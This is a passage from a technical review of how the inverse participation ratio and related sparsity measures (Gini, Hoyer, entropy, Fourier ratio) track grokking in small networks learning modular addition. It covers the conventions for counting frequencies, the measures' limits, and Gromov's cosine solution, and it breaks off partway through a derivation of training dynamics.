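# The inverse participation ratio and other sparsity measures as progress measures for grokking in Fourier weights

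## Modular addition, grokking and periodic weights

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how concentrated a set of values is. It is high when a few values make up nearly all of the total and low when the total is spread across many. Physicists use it to describe waves that stay confined to a small region. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, applied it to a small neural network learning an arithmetic rule and found that it rose as the network went from fitting only its training examples to getting new ones right as well. Researchers call that late change grokking, and several groups have since used the IPR and related measures of sparsity (few large entries, the rest near zero) to track it from inside the network.

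### The task

The rule is modular addition. Choose a whole number p, add two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and keep the remainder after division by p. Mathematicians write the result (a + b) mod p. A clock works this way with p = 12: five hours after nine o'clock it is two. With p = 97, the sum of 60 and 50 is 110, which leaves 13. All the possible questions fit into a table with p rows and p columns, and for p = 5 the whole of it is small enough to print:

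| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For p = 97 the table has 9,409 cells. The experimenter trains the network on a random fraction of them, often about a third, and holds back the rest as the test set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the network's task to solving a Sudoku, since it must fill in the blanks using the cells it has seen.

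A person can see that each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, but the network's inputs don't show this pattern. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't show that 3 is next to 4, and the network must learn any order among the numbers from the examples. It outputs p scores, one for each possible result, and its prediction is the result with the highest score. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the scores on the training examples are from the right answers.

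### Two networks

Most of the experiments use one of two designs. The simpler is a two-layer network, with one layer of hidden neurons between input and output. Each hidden neuron has p weights for the first number, p weights for the second, and p output weights. Because a one-hot vector contains a single 1, it picks out one weight from each input list. If u, v and w are the three lists of a neuron, its contribution to the score of a candidate answer c is

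w[c] · f(u[a] + v[b])

and the network adds up these contributions over all its neurons. The activation function f is either the square of its input or the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Squaring makes the mathematics easy to follow, since (u[a] + v[b])² contains the product 2u[a]v[b], a term that depends on both numbers together. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, use 128 hidden neurons with the square. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, train 512 neurons with ReLU and give each neuron a single input list that serves for both numbers.

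The other design is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models. Its input is the sequence "a, b, =". An embedding, which is a table of learned vectors, turns each number into a list of 128 values. An attention layer then combines the information about a and b at the "=" position, a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes it, and a final matrix produces the p scores. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a transformer adds modulo 113. Mehendale and Chopra train a nearly identical one to add modulo 97.

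Both designs contain lists of p weights, one for each number from 0 to p − 1. In the two-layer network these are the neurons' input and output lists, and in the transformer each of the 128 embedding coordinates gives one such list. One can therefore plot the weights in a list against their numbers and look at the shape of the curve.

Many of the runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in addition to the update that lowers the loss. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight with no opposing updates from the loss falls to about 2% of its starting size within 4,000 steps.

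### Grokking

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, without weight decay. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. The network generalised very little to the held-out examples until step 100,000, and its accuracy on them was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. Modular division is closely related to modular addition. Power and colleagues point out that, for a prime p, renaming the symbols turns division of non-zero numbers modulo p into subtraction modulo p − 1. The two tasks are therefore equivalent for a network that receives the numbers as unrelated symbols.

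The length of the delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. On another of their tasks, composing rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% when the training share was around 25 to 30%. Weight decay had the largest effect of the training changes they tried, and more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the others. The network never generalised on some tables, including the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even when trained on 95% of the cells.

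Modular addition has since become the standard test bed for grokking. He and colleagues call it a "canonical" problem, as does *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). To compare runs, researchers define a grokking onset, the first training step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold. Mehendale and Chopra set theirs at 95%. They trained 30 transformers that differed only in their random seed, each on 30% of the table, and all of them fitted their training examples within 250 steps. The onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000 in 29 of the runs, and the remaining run had not reached it when training stopped at step 25,000. In their two-layer network, the gap between fitting the training examples and the onset was much narrower, with training accuracy at about 98% by step 8,000 and the onset near step 12,600.

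Weight decay often determines whether a run groks, but grokking can occur without it. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning training rules that keep a network from fitting its examples too freely. Gromov's two-layer network, however, grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which also uses addition modulo 97, reports that both too little and too much weight decay prevent generalisation.

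### Periodic weights and the Fourier transform

A network that has memorised its examples and one that has grokked can both have perfect training accuracy, but their weights look different. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) plots the 97 input weights of one neuron before and after grokking. After grokking, the weights rise and fall in a regular wave. Cosine curves that He and colleagues fitted to the weights of three trained neurons at p = 23 matched them almost perfectly.

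Waves suit the task because modular addition is a rotation. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding b means moving b places around it, with 0 following p − 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer adds numbers this way. Its embedding turns each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, and the later layers combine these using the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles.

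The discrete Fourier transform makes "looks like a wave" precise. It rewrites any list of p weights as a constant plus a sum of cosine waves. For odd p,

w[a] = m + Σ Aₖ cos(2πka/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Here m is the average of the list. The frequency k is the number of complete waves that fit between 0 and p, the amplitude Aₖ is the height of those waves, and the phase φₖ is how far they are shifted sideways. With p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so the 48 amplitudes, 48 phases and m make 97 numbers, as many as there are weights. Any list of weights, however irregular, can be described exactly this way.

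The squared length of the list (the sum of its squared entries) also splits up by frequency, into p·m² plus the sum of (p/2)·Aₖ² over all k. The power share of a frequency is its term divided by the total, and all the shares, including that of the constant, sum to 1. For p = 5, the list (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) is a cosine of frequency 1. Its squared length is 2.5, all of it at frequency 1. The list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) belongs to a neuron that responds only to the number 0. Its shares are 0.2 for the constant and 0.4 for each of the two frequencies, so a weight list with a single nonzero entry has its power spread over every frequency.

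Random weights also spread their power across many frequencies. If the 97 entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, each of the 48 frequencies holds about 2% of the power on average, and the largest typically holds only about 9%. A pure cosine has 100% of its power at one frequency. Training moves a generalising neuron's weights from the random spread towards a pure cosine, and the IPR, which is the sum of the squared power shares, measures this concentration as a single number. The power shares don't depend on phase, so shifting a cosine leaves them unchanged.

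Papers differ in how they count frequencies. At whole numbers, waves of frequency k and p − k take the same values, so Wang and colleagues count them as one, as the formula above does. Other papers list them separately with half the power each, which lowers the maximum IPR.

Individual neurons settle on one frequency each, while the network as a whole needs several. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the embedding has noticeable power at only six of its 56 frequencies, and the later layers make real use of five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 are well described by a single frequency, which explains more than 85% of the variation in their activity. In Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer networks, by contrast, about 45 of the 48 frequencies are needed to account for 99% of the first layer's power, summed over all neurons. A spectrum of the whole layer would therefore look almost flat even if every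 neuron had only one frequency, so sparsity has to be measured neuron by neuron.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes two-layer ReLU networks whose input weights are close to a square wave, which jumps between two values, rather than a cosine. An ideal square wave has about four fifths of its power at its base frequency and the rest at odd multiples of it, so a neuron with such weights is perfectly periodic even though its power is not all at one frequency. In other ReLU networks, He and colleagues found cosines, though they trained those networks on the complete addition table, with no held-out data.

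### Why a progress measure

Test accuracy gives little warning of grokking. It depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest of the p scores, and the scores can shift a long way before any prediction changes. Test loss is finer-grained, but it can rise before grokking. In Power and colleagues' division run, it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Someone watching one of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers at step 5,000 would have seen perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, and could not have told from these whether grokking would begin in 1,500 steps, in 16,000, or not at all during the run.

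A progress measure is a quantity, computed during training, that is meant to track the gradual formation of a solution while accuracy is still flat. The idea comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to determine whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. Measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values showed that they had been moving steadily towards the relevant bits throughout the plateau. Barak and colleagues required a progress measure to predict the time to success from the state of training.

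Nanda and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition. They found that their transformer built its wave-based method between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. They could show this only because they had already analyzed the finished network and knew which frequencies it used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that comparing copies of a network saved at different points in training can also help predict its later abilities or failures. However, Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

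The concentration of a neuron's weights on one frequency is an attractive candidate for a progress measure because one can compute it from the weights alone, without test examples and without knowing which frequency will dominate. The questions are whether it tracks generalisation, rising whenever test accuracy rises, and whether it can predict generalisation, which would require it to rise beforehand and to stay low in runs that never generalise.

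## What the inverse participation ratio and other sparsity measures compute

Papers differ in what they put into the IPR formula. A perfect cosine scores 1 in one paper and 1/2 in another, so comparing training runs across papers requires knowing exactly which inputs each one used.

### The formula

Take the Fourier coefficients of one weight list and write their sizes down as a list v. Gromov and Doshi and colleagues define the IPR as

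IPR = (‖v‖₂ᵣ / ‖v‖₂)²ʳ

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring how big a list is. ‖v‖₂ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares, and ‖v‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers. The number r is a free choice. With r = 1 the formula gives 1 for every list and so cannot tell one list from another, while a larger r gives more weight to the largest entries. Physicists usually take r = 2, and grokking researchers have kept that choice. The outer power then cancels the roots:

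IPR = Σ vₖ⁴ / (Σ vₖ²)²

The inverse participation ratio is the sum of the squared power shares, Σ sₖ², where sₖ = vₖ² / Σ vⱼ² is the power share of frequency k. It equals the probability that two units of power picked at random from the spectrum belong to the same frequency. Economists measure market concentration with the same sum, using firms' market shares.

If m frequencies share the power equally, each has a share of 1/m and the IPR is m × 1/m² = 1/m, so 1/IPR is the effective number of frequencies, which need not be a whole number. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an IPR of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, or about 1.9 effective frequencies. With n entries in the sum, the IPR ranges from 1/n, when all shares are equal, to 1, when a single entry has all the power.

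The largest share always lies between the IPR and the square root of the IPR. In the example, these bounds are 0.54 and 0.73, and the largest share is 0.7. Once one frequency dominates, the IPR is close to the square of that frequency's share.

### Origin in the physics of localised waves

The IPR comes from the study of electrons in disordered solids. An electron's wave can spread through the whole material or be localised, meaning confined near a few atoms. The probability of finding the electron at each atom corresponds to the power share. A wave spread evenly over N atoms has an IPR of 1/N, and a wave confined to one atom has an IPR of 1. He et al. cite a 1993 review of localisation by Kramer and MacKinnon as the source. Network theorists use the same quantity to check whether an eigenvector, a characteristic pattern of a network, is concentrated on a few nodes.

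Gromov adopted the IPR to measure how far a network had learned periodic features. He had already written down an exact set of cosine weights that solves modular addition.

The Fourier transform is needed because a cosine is concentrated only in frequency and is spread out over the numbers 0 to p − 1. Without the transform, a pure cosine would score 3/(2p), about 0.015 for 97 weights, and random weights would score about 0.030, so the IPR would fall as a neuron became periodic.

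The transform must also suit the task. Writing each non-zero number as a power of a fixed number g turns modular multiplication into addition of exponents, just as it turns division into subtraction. For p = 5 and g = 2, listing the numbers by exponent gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) shows that the weights of networks trained on multiplication are periodic in this order, and reorders each weight list before taking its transform. In ordinary numerical order, the same weights would have their power spread over nearly every frequency, and their IPR would be about as low as that of random weights. Using the IPR therefore requires knowing the order in which the weights will be periodic.

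### Three ways of counting a frequency

The formula leaves open what counts as one entry in the sum. Three conventions are in use.

If k and p − k are counted as separate entries, each holds half of a cosine's power, so a pure cosine has an IPR of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Mehendale and Chopra count this way and state that a unit tuned to a single frequency scores 1/2.

One can instead count each frequency once, with all its power, so that a pure cosine scores 1. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives 1 as the IPR of the exact cosine solution, which is consistent with this method. A program that computes only the non-redundant half of the spectrum, as is common for real-valued data, would count this way automatically.

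The remaining convention treats the sine and cosine parts of a frequency as separate entries. He and colleagues expand the weights in a basis of one constant, 11 cosines and 11 sines for p = 23. A cosine with phase φ splits up as

cos(θ + φ) = cos φ · cos θ − sin φ · sin θ

so its two shares are cos²φ and sin²φ, and its IPR is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ. The result is 1 for an unshifted cosine and 1/2 at a phase of 45 degrees. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the average is 3/4. He and colleagues found nearly even phases among the neurons of each frequency, so a network of perfect cosines would have a mean IPR of about 0.75 in their plots.

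For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected IPR is (2p + 1)/(p(p + 2)) in the two-sided count, (4p − 1)/(p(p + 2)) with each frequency counted once, and 3/(p + 2) in the sine and cosine basis.

| Entries in the sum | Pure cosine | Random weights, p = 97 | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| k and p − k separately | 1/2 | 0.020 | Mehendale and Chopra |
| Each frequency once | 1 | 0.040 | *Grokking Modular Polynomials* |
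| Sine and cosine parts separately | 1/2 to 1, average 3/4 | 0.030 | He and colleagues |

In each row, the pure cosine scores about 25 times as high as random weights, so the conventions give about the same relative change even though their absolute values differ. Doubling a two-sided IPR converts it into one that counts each frequency once, provided the list's average is close to zero. For a single neuron in the sine and cosine basis, there is no fixed conversion factor because the factor depends on the phase.

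The random values are well above the minimum. With each frequency counted once, 0.040 corresponds to about 25 effective frequencies rather than 48, because chance makes some shares several times larger than others. The random values also depend strongly on p. For p = 11, which *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses for sums of four numbers, random weights have an average IPR of 0.30. For p = 97, an IPR of 0.30 would mean that one frequency had between 30 and 55% of the power. An IPR value therefore means little unless the modulus and the convention are given with it.

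Two of the founding papers do not specify whether the count is one-sided or two-sided. Doshi and colleagues give the range of the IPR as 1/p to 1 and say that periodic lists score higher, but they give no value for a pure cosine. The range does not determine the convention, because a two-sided count gives a cosine only 1/2 but still reaches both limits, with 1/p for a list with a single non-zero weight and 1 for a constant list. Mehendale and Chopra follow Doshi and colleagues' definition and read it as two-sided.

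Gromov plots the IPR of his exact solution as a dashed line but doesn't give its value. His sum covers all of a neuron's input weights, which gives 2p coefficients, p for each of the two input numbers. If the two sets of weights are cosines of equal size, combining them gives half the score each would get separately. Gromov's curves are therefore best compared with his dashed line.

The number of frequencies that an IPR value implies depends on whether the sine and cosine parts of a frequency are counted together or separately. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, applied Gromov's formula to networks that add modulo 113. The mean IPR was 0.43 in networks that had grokked and 0.53 in networks that had learned without a delay. If each frequency were counted once, these values would mean that a typical neuron mixes about two frequencies. Manning-Coe and colleagues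 conclude instead that each neuron has one frequency, with its power split between a sine and a cosine part. Their maps of the coefficients show single frequencies, which supports this.

The numbers fit that picture only loosely. In a sine and cosine basis, pure waves with evenly spread phases would average 0.75. In a two-sided count, a list's ratio can exceed 1/2 only if a sizeable part of its power is in the constant term, so a mean of 0.53 would require some neurons with a large constant term. The similarity of the two means is informative under any convention because both come from the same calculation, but their absolute size is much harder to interpret.

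### From one neuron to a whole network

The formula applies to one list of weights, but a network has hundreds. Gromov takes the plain average of the IPR over the neurons of the first layer. Doshi et al. average the IPRs of each neuron's two input lists and its output list, then average the results over all neurons. He et al. also include both input and output weights. Mehendale and Chopra use only the input weights for the number a. Their transformer has no such input lists, so they compute the IPR separately for each of the 128 embedding coordinates.

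These choices can matter if the input and output weights become periodic at different times. An average over both layers would then rise in two steps, while an average over the input weights alone would rise in one.

Averaging the IPR over neurons also hides how they differ. If half the neurons in a network are pure cosines with an IPR of 1 and the other half are still random with an IPR of 0.04, the mean is 0.52. If every neuron instead mixes two frequencies equally, the mean is 0.50, so a curve of the mean IPR would barely separate the two networks. The effective number of frequencies is also misleading if it is calculated as one divided by the mean IPR. This gives 1.9 for the first network, while the average of the neurons' own effective numbers is about 13.

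A histogram of the per-neuron values distinguishes the two cases, with two humps for the first network and one for the second. Doshi and colleagues observed two humps in networks trained with wrong answers on some examples, which learned the rule while also memorising the errors. The neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group, with the mean between them. In a run without wrong answers, the whole histogram moved towards high values.

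### Other measures of sparsity

Several other formulas turn a spectrum into one number. They differ in how much weight they give to the largest entries and to the many small ones.

The entropy of the power shares is H = −Σ sₖ ln sₖ. Its exponential, exp(H), is another effective number of frequencies, and like 1/IPR it equals m when m frequencies share the power equally. When the shares are unequal, exp(H) is larger than 1/IPR because small shares count for more in it. Random weights with 48 frequencies have about 25 effective frequencies by the IPR and about 32 by entropy. The effective rank of a weight matrix is the same calculation applied to its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. The spectral IPR applies the fourth-power formula to singular values. A high spectral IPR need not mean that any weights are periodic.

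**Gini coefficient.** Economists developed this measure for inequality of wealth. Sort the N entries from smallest to largest, c₍₁₎ to c₍N₎, and compute

G = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σ c) · (N − k + ½)/N

The Gini coefficient uses a sum that weights each entry by its rank, with the smallest entries getting the largest weights. If m of N entries are equal and the rest are zero, the coefficient is 1 − m/N. Nanda and colleagues used it on their transformer.

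**Hoyer measure.** This compares two norms, the sum of the entries' sizes (‖c‖₁) and their ordinary length (‖c‖₂):

Hoyer = (√N − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂) / (√N − 1)

This measure is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. Mehendale and Chopra compute it on the raw first-layer weights, without a Fourier transform, so it measures sparsity in the weights themselves rather than periodicity. They also record the fraction of these weights with an absolute value below 0.001.

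**Fourier ratio.** A lower ratio ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂ means a sparser list. *The Fourier Ratio* (Burstein, Iosevich and Nathan, 2026) uses it to measure how complex a signal is, and describes it as behaving like the square root of an effective number of entries. For example, five equal entries give √5, whose square is 5. The paper proves that if the ratio is at most r, and only the r²/η² largest entries (rounded up) are kept, the discarded entries have norm at most η‖c‖₂. This bound is conservative. For five equal entries and η = 1/2, it calls for 20 entries, although keeping five loses nothing.

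Burstein and colleagues give the example of a slowly decaying list, with entries 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which they say is not even approximately sparse. This example shows how the Fourier ratio differs from the IPR. For 48 entries, the square of the Fourier ratio is about 12, while 1/IPR is only 2.4. The power is fairly concentrated, with 62% in the first entry and 90% in the first five. The Fourier ratio is large because it adds up sizes, and the many small entries contribute far more to a sum of sizes than to a sum of squares.

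**Power in the top few frequencies.** Two related measures are the sum of the largest shares of power and the number of frequencies needed to reach a set fraction of the total. Mehendale and Chopra find that about four frequencies hold 90% of the power in their transformer's embedding. Both measures are easy to interpret, but they depend on the chosen cut-off.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduces two further quantities, Fourier Frequency Density and Fourier Coefficient Ratio, and uses them to compare arithmetic tasks.

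### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures against six properties, several borrowed from the economics of inequality. One of the measures, a kurtosis-type measure built from fourth powers, has the same formula as the IPR with r = 2.

| Criterion | Requirement | Gini | Hoyer | Fourth-power measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
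| Robin Hood | Moving some of a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by a constant changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to all entries lowers sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Joining a list to a copy of itself changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Bill Gates | Making one entry ever larger raises sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
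| Babies | Adding zeros raises sparsity | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for that reason. The fourth-power measure fails three, but these failures matter less for Fourier weights than they appear to in the table.

Whether the IPR fails the Robin Hood test depends on whether amplitude or power moves between entries. Hurley and Rickard move amplitude. In the list (0.3, 1, 2), shifting 0.01 from the middle entry to the smallest raises the IPR from 0.656 to 0.659, when it should fall. The shift slightly reduces the total power, so the unchanged largest entry has a bigger share of it. If power moves instead, the total stays the same and the IPR always falls. The IPR therefore passes the test as a measure of how a neuron's power is distributed.

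Cloning and Babies both change the length of the list, which stays constant within one training run because p is fixed. The IPR must fail Cloning for 1/IPR to count active frequencies, since two copies of a spectrum side by side have twice as many active frequencies and 1/IPR must double. Adding unused frequencies doesn't change 1/IPR, so the IPR also fails Babies.

Another of Hurley and Rickard's findings matters more for progress measures. They filled lists with ones and zeros and gradually increased the proportion of zeros. The fourth-power measure hardly moved until the lists were almost entirely zeros, and then rose steeply. The same thing happens when the power is shared equally among fewer and fewer of 48 frequencies:

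| Frequencies in use | 48 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If a neuron steadily loses half of its remaining frequencies every thousand steps, a plot of its IPR will look flat at first and then rise steeply. A sharp bend in an IPR curve is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the network. Plotting the IPR on a logarithmic axis removes this distortion. The Gini coefficient has the opposite problem, because it rises mostly early and hardly changes as a neuron goes from three frequencies to one.

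### Two spectra on which the measures disagree

Different sparsity measures can rank the same two spectra in opposite orders. For example, suppose spectra A and B each cover 48 frequencies, with each frequency counted once. In spectrum A, one frequency has 90% of the power and the other 47 share the remaining 10% equally. In spectrum B, five frequencies have 20% each and the others have none.

| Measure | Spectrum A | Spectrum B | Sparser |
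|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 0.81 | 0.20 | A |
| Effective number, 1/IPR | 1.2 | 5 | A |
| Exponential of entropy | 2.0 | 5 | A |
| Power in the top frequency | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Power in the top five | 0.91 | 1.00 | B |
| Gini coefficient of power shares | 0.88 | 0.90 | B |
| Gini coefficient of amplitudes | 0.28 | 0.90 | B |
| Hoyer measure of amplitudes | 0.64 | 0.79 | B |
| Fourier ratio of amplitudes | 3.1 | 2.2 | B |

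The two measures disagree because of the 47 small shares in A. Each is about 0.002, or about 0.0000045 when squared, so together they add only 0.0002 to the IPR. Nearly all of the 0.81 comes from 0.9². The Gini coefficient weights the smallest shares most, so these 47 shares lower A's coefficient substantially, while B has 43 frequencies with no power.

Computing the Gini coefficient from amplitudes instead of power shares makes the contrast stronger, because an amplitude is proportional to the square root of a power share. The top frequency in A has 423 times the power of any other but only about 21 times the amplitude, so A's Gini coefficient falls from 0.88 to 0.28. A paper that reports a Gini coefficient therefore needs to state which of the two it used, just as a paper that reports an IPR needs to state how it counted frequencies. The choice of cut-off can also reverse the order of A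 and B. A needs one frequency to reach 90% of its power and B needs five, but to reach 99%, A needs 44 and B still needs five.

Which order is right depends on the object being measured. In the exact solution for a two-layer network, every neuron has a single frequency. Spectrum A is such a neuron with some noise, and B is a neuron that has not settled on a frequency, so the IPR ranks them correctly. A transformer's embedding as a whole, however, uses several frequencies, so B would be close to a finished solution and A would be an unusual one. B's IPR of 0.2 would make it look poorly developed, while its Gini coefficient would be near the maximum. A low IPR can also mislead for single embedding coordinates, which can combine several of the embedding's frequencies even when the network has generalised.

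### What the IPR leaves out

Because the IPR depends only on the sizes of the power shares, networks that behave very differently can have the same IPR.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a neuron's weights does not depend on which frequency dominates them. If every neuron in a network settled on frequency 7, the mean IPR would be as high as in a network whose neurons together covered all the frequencies. He et al. built both kinds of network for p = 23, using 128 neurons with pure cosine weights of a fixed size. Counting each frequency once, the mean IPR is 1 in both cases, but the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11 frequencies present and averaged 1.64 with a single frequency. Guessing all 23 answers with equal probability gives a loss of 3.14, so the single-frequency networks had captured only part of the task.

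Phase is missing too, except in the sine and cosine basis, where it affects the score for reasons unrelated to the task. The part of a neuron's output that points to the right answer is proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w)

where φᵤ and φᵥ are the phases of its two input waves and φ_w is the phase of its output wave. Gromov showed that the neurons' contributions add up at the correct answer, c = a + b mod p, when φ_w = φᵤ + φᵥ. This relation is phase alignment. If one shifted every output wave by a random amount, the contributions would largely cancel and the network would fail, with its IPR unchanged. He and colleagues therefore track phase alignment as a separate quantity alongside the IPR.

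Phases must also vary from neuron to neuron so that unwanted terms in the output cancel. When He and colleagues restricted the phases to one fifth of the circle, with all frequencies present, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing.

The IPR also doesn't depend on which frequencies hold the leftover power. An ideal square wave, with its leftover fifth of the power at odd multiples of the base frequency, has an IPR of about 2/3 when each frequency counts once. A cosine with the right amount of random noise has the same IPR. This particularly affects networks with ReLU neurons, because He and colleagues found that training added small amounts of power at multiples of a neuron's frequency even when the neuron started with a single frequency. A ReLU network can therefore be perfectly periodic and still have an IPR below the maximum.

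The IPR does not depend on the overall scale of a neuron's weights. A neuron whose weights are a thousand times smaller than its neighbours' has almost no influence on the output, but it counts as much as they do in the network's mean IPR. Weight decay shrinks all of a neuron's weights by the same factor, so it leaves every power share unchanged and cannot raise the IPR by itself. Any increase has to come from the updates that lower the loss, or from their interaction with weight decay.

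## Theory: why training concentrates a neuron on one frequency

Gromov's exact solution shows how cosine weights add two numbers and why their phases must be aligned.

### Adding with cosines

The solution is for the two-layer network with the squared activation. Each neuron has one frequency k and three phases:

u[a] = cos(2πka/p + φᵤ)
v[b] = cos(2πkb/p + φᵥ)
w[c] = cos(2πkc/p + φ_w)

Write A, B and C for the three angles. The neuron adds cos A and cos B, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by cos C. The square expands to

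(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum a + b. Multiplying it by cos C gives ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C), and the part with the minus sign is

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w)

Under the phase-alignment condition, φᵤ + φᵥ = φ_w, the phases cancel and leave ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). At the correct answer, this term equals ½ for every frequency, so all neurons move the score in the same direction. At a wrong answer, it is positive for some frequencies and negative for others. The cosines over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies sum to (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and to −½ at every wrong one.

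Multiplying out the whole neuron gives eight further terms, each still containing φᵤ, φᵥ or both. For example, ½ cos(A − B + C) keeps the phase 2φᵤ. Gromov draws the two input phases at random for each neuron, so these terms have random signs and largely cancel across neurons. With p = 97 and 480 neurons, ten for each frequency, the useful terms add up to 240 at the correct answer and −2.5 at each wrong one, while the other eight together typically contribute about 22 in either direction.

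The useful part grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the leftover grows only as the square root of that number, so a wider network is more accurate. The additional neurons repeat the existing frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation. Gromov found that trained networks come close to this solution, with φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w clustered around 0, and that their phases cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases do.

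A neuron with a single input list for both numbers, as in the networks of He and colleagues, has φᵤ = φᵥ. The phase condition then also removes the phase from ¼ cos(2A − C), which adds up at the wrong answer c = 2a, and a matching term adds up at c = 2b. He and colleagues prove that these false peaks are half as high as the true one when all frequencies are equally represented and the phases are balanced, so the network still answers correctly, but by a smaller margin.

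The same weights work with ReLU if there are enough neurons. Wang and colleagues calculated that a ReLU neuron with random input phases and a matching output phase contributes 4/(3π²) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) on average. This is the same wave as before, with a height of about 0.14 instead of ½. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

### Perfect cosines that cannot add

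A network of pure cosines with random output phases fails even though its IPR stays at the maximum. In the 480-neuron example, the useful terms then add up to about 8 instead of 240, and the other terms, at about 22, obscure them.

Reversing the sign of every output weight does even more damage. It shifts each output wave by half a turn, so the useful contribution to the correct answer becomes −240 and the network gets essentially every question wrong. The power shares stay the same under every way of counting frequencies, so the IPR stays at its highest possible value.

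A high IPR isn't necessary for addition either. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed weights for the squared network that fit every cell of the addition table without any sparsity in their Fourier spectra. Since a high IPR is neither sufficient nor necessary, any link between the IPR and generalisation must depend on which weights training reaches.

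### How one frequency comes to dominate

He et al. worked out what happens inside a neuron early in training. They analyzed a two-layer network with the squared activation and one input list per neuron, trained from small random weights on the complete table.

While the weights are small, all scores are close to 0 and the network gives each of the p answers nearly the same probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to increasing the difference between the average score of the correct answers and the average of all scores. Each neuron's contribution to this difference depends only on its own weights, so the neurons develop independently.

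The frequencies within a neuron also develop independently. At frequency k, let α be the amplitude of the input wave, β the amplitude of the output wave, and D = 2φᵤ − φ_w the misalignment, which is 0 when the phase condition holds. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero over the full table. What remains of the neuron's contribution is proportional to a sum with one term per frequency:

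Σ αₖ² βₖ cos Dₖ

Training follows the slope of this sum upwards, which gives three equations for each frequency:

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D
dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D
dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign before α²/β, but the derivation in its appendix gives the plus sign.)

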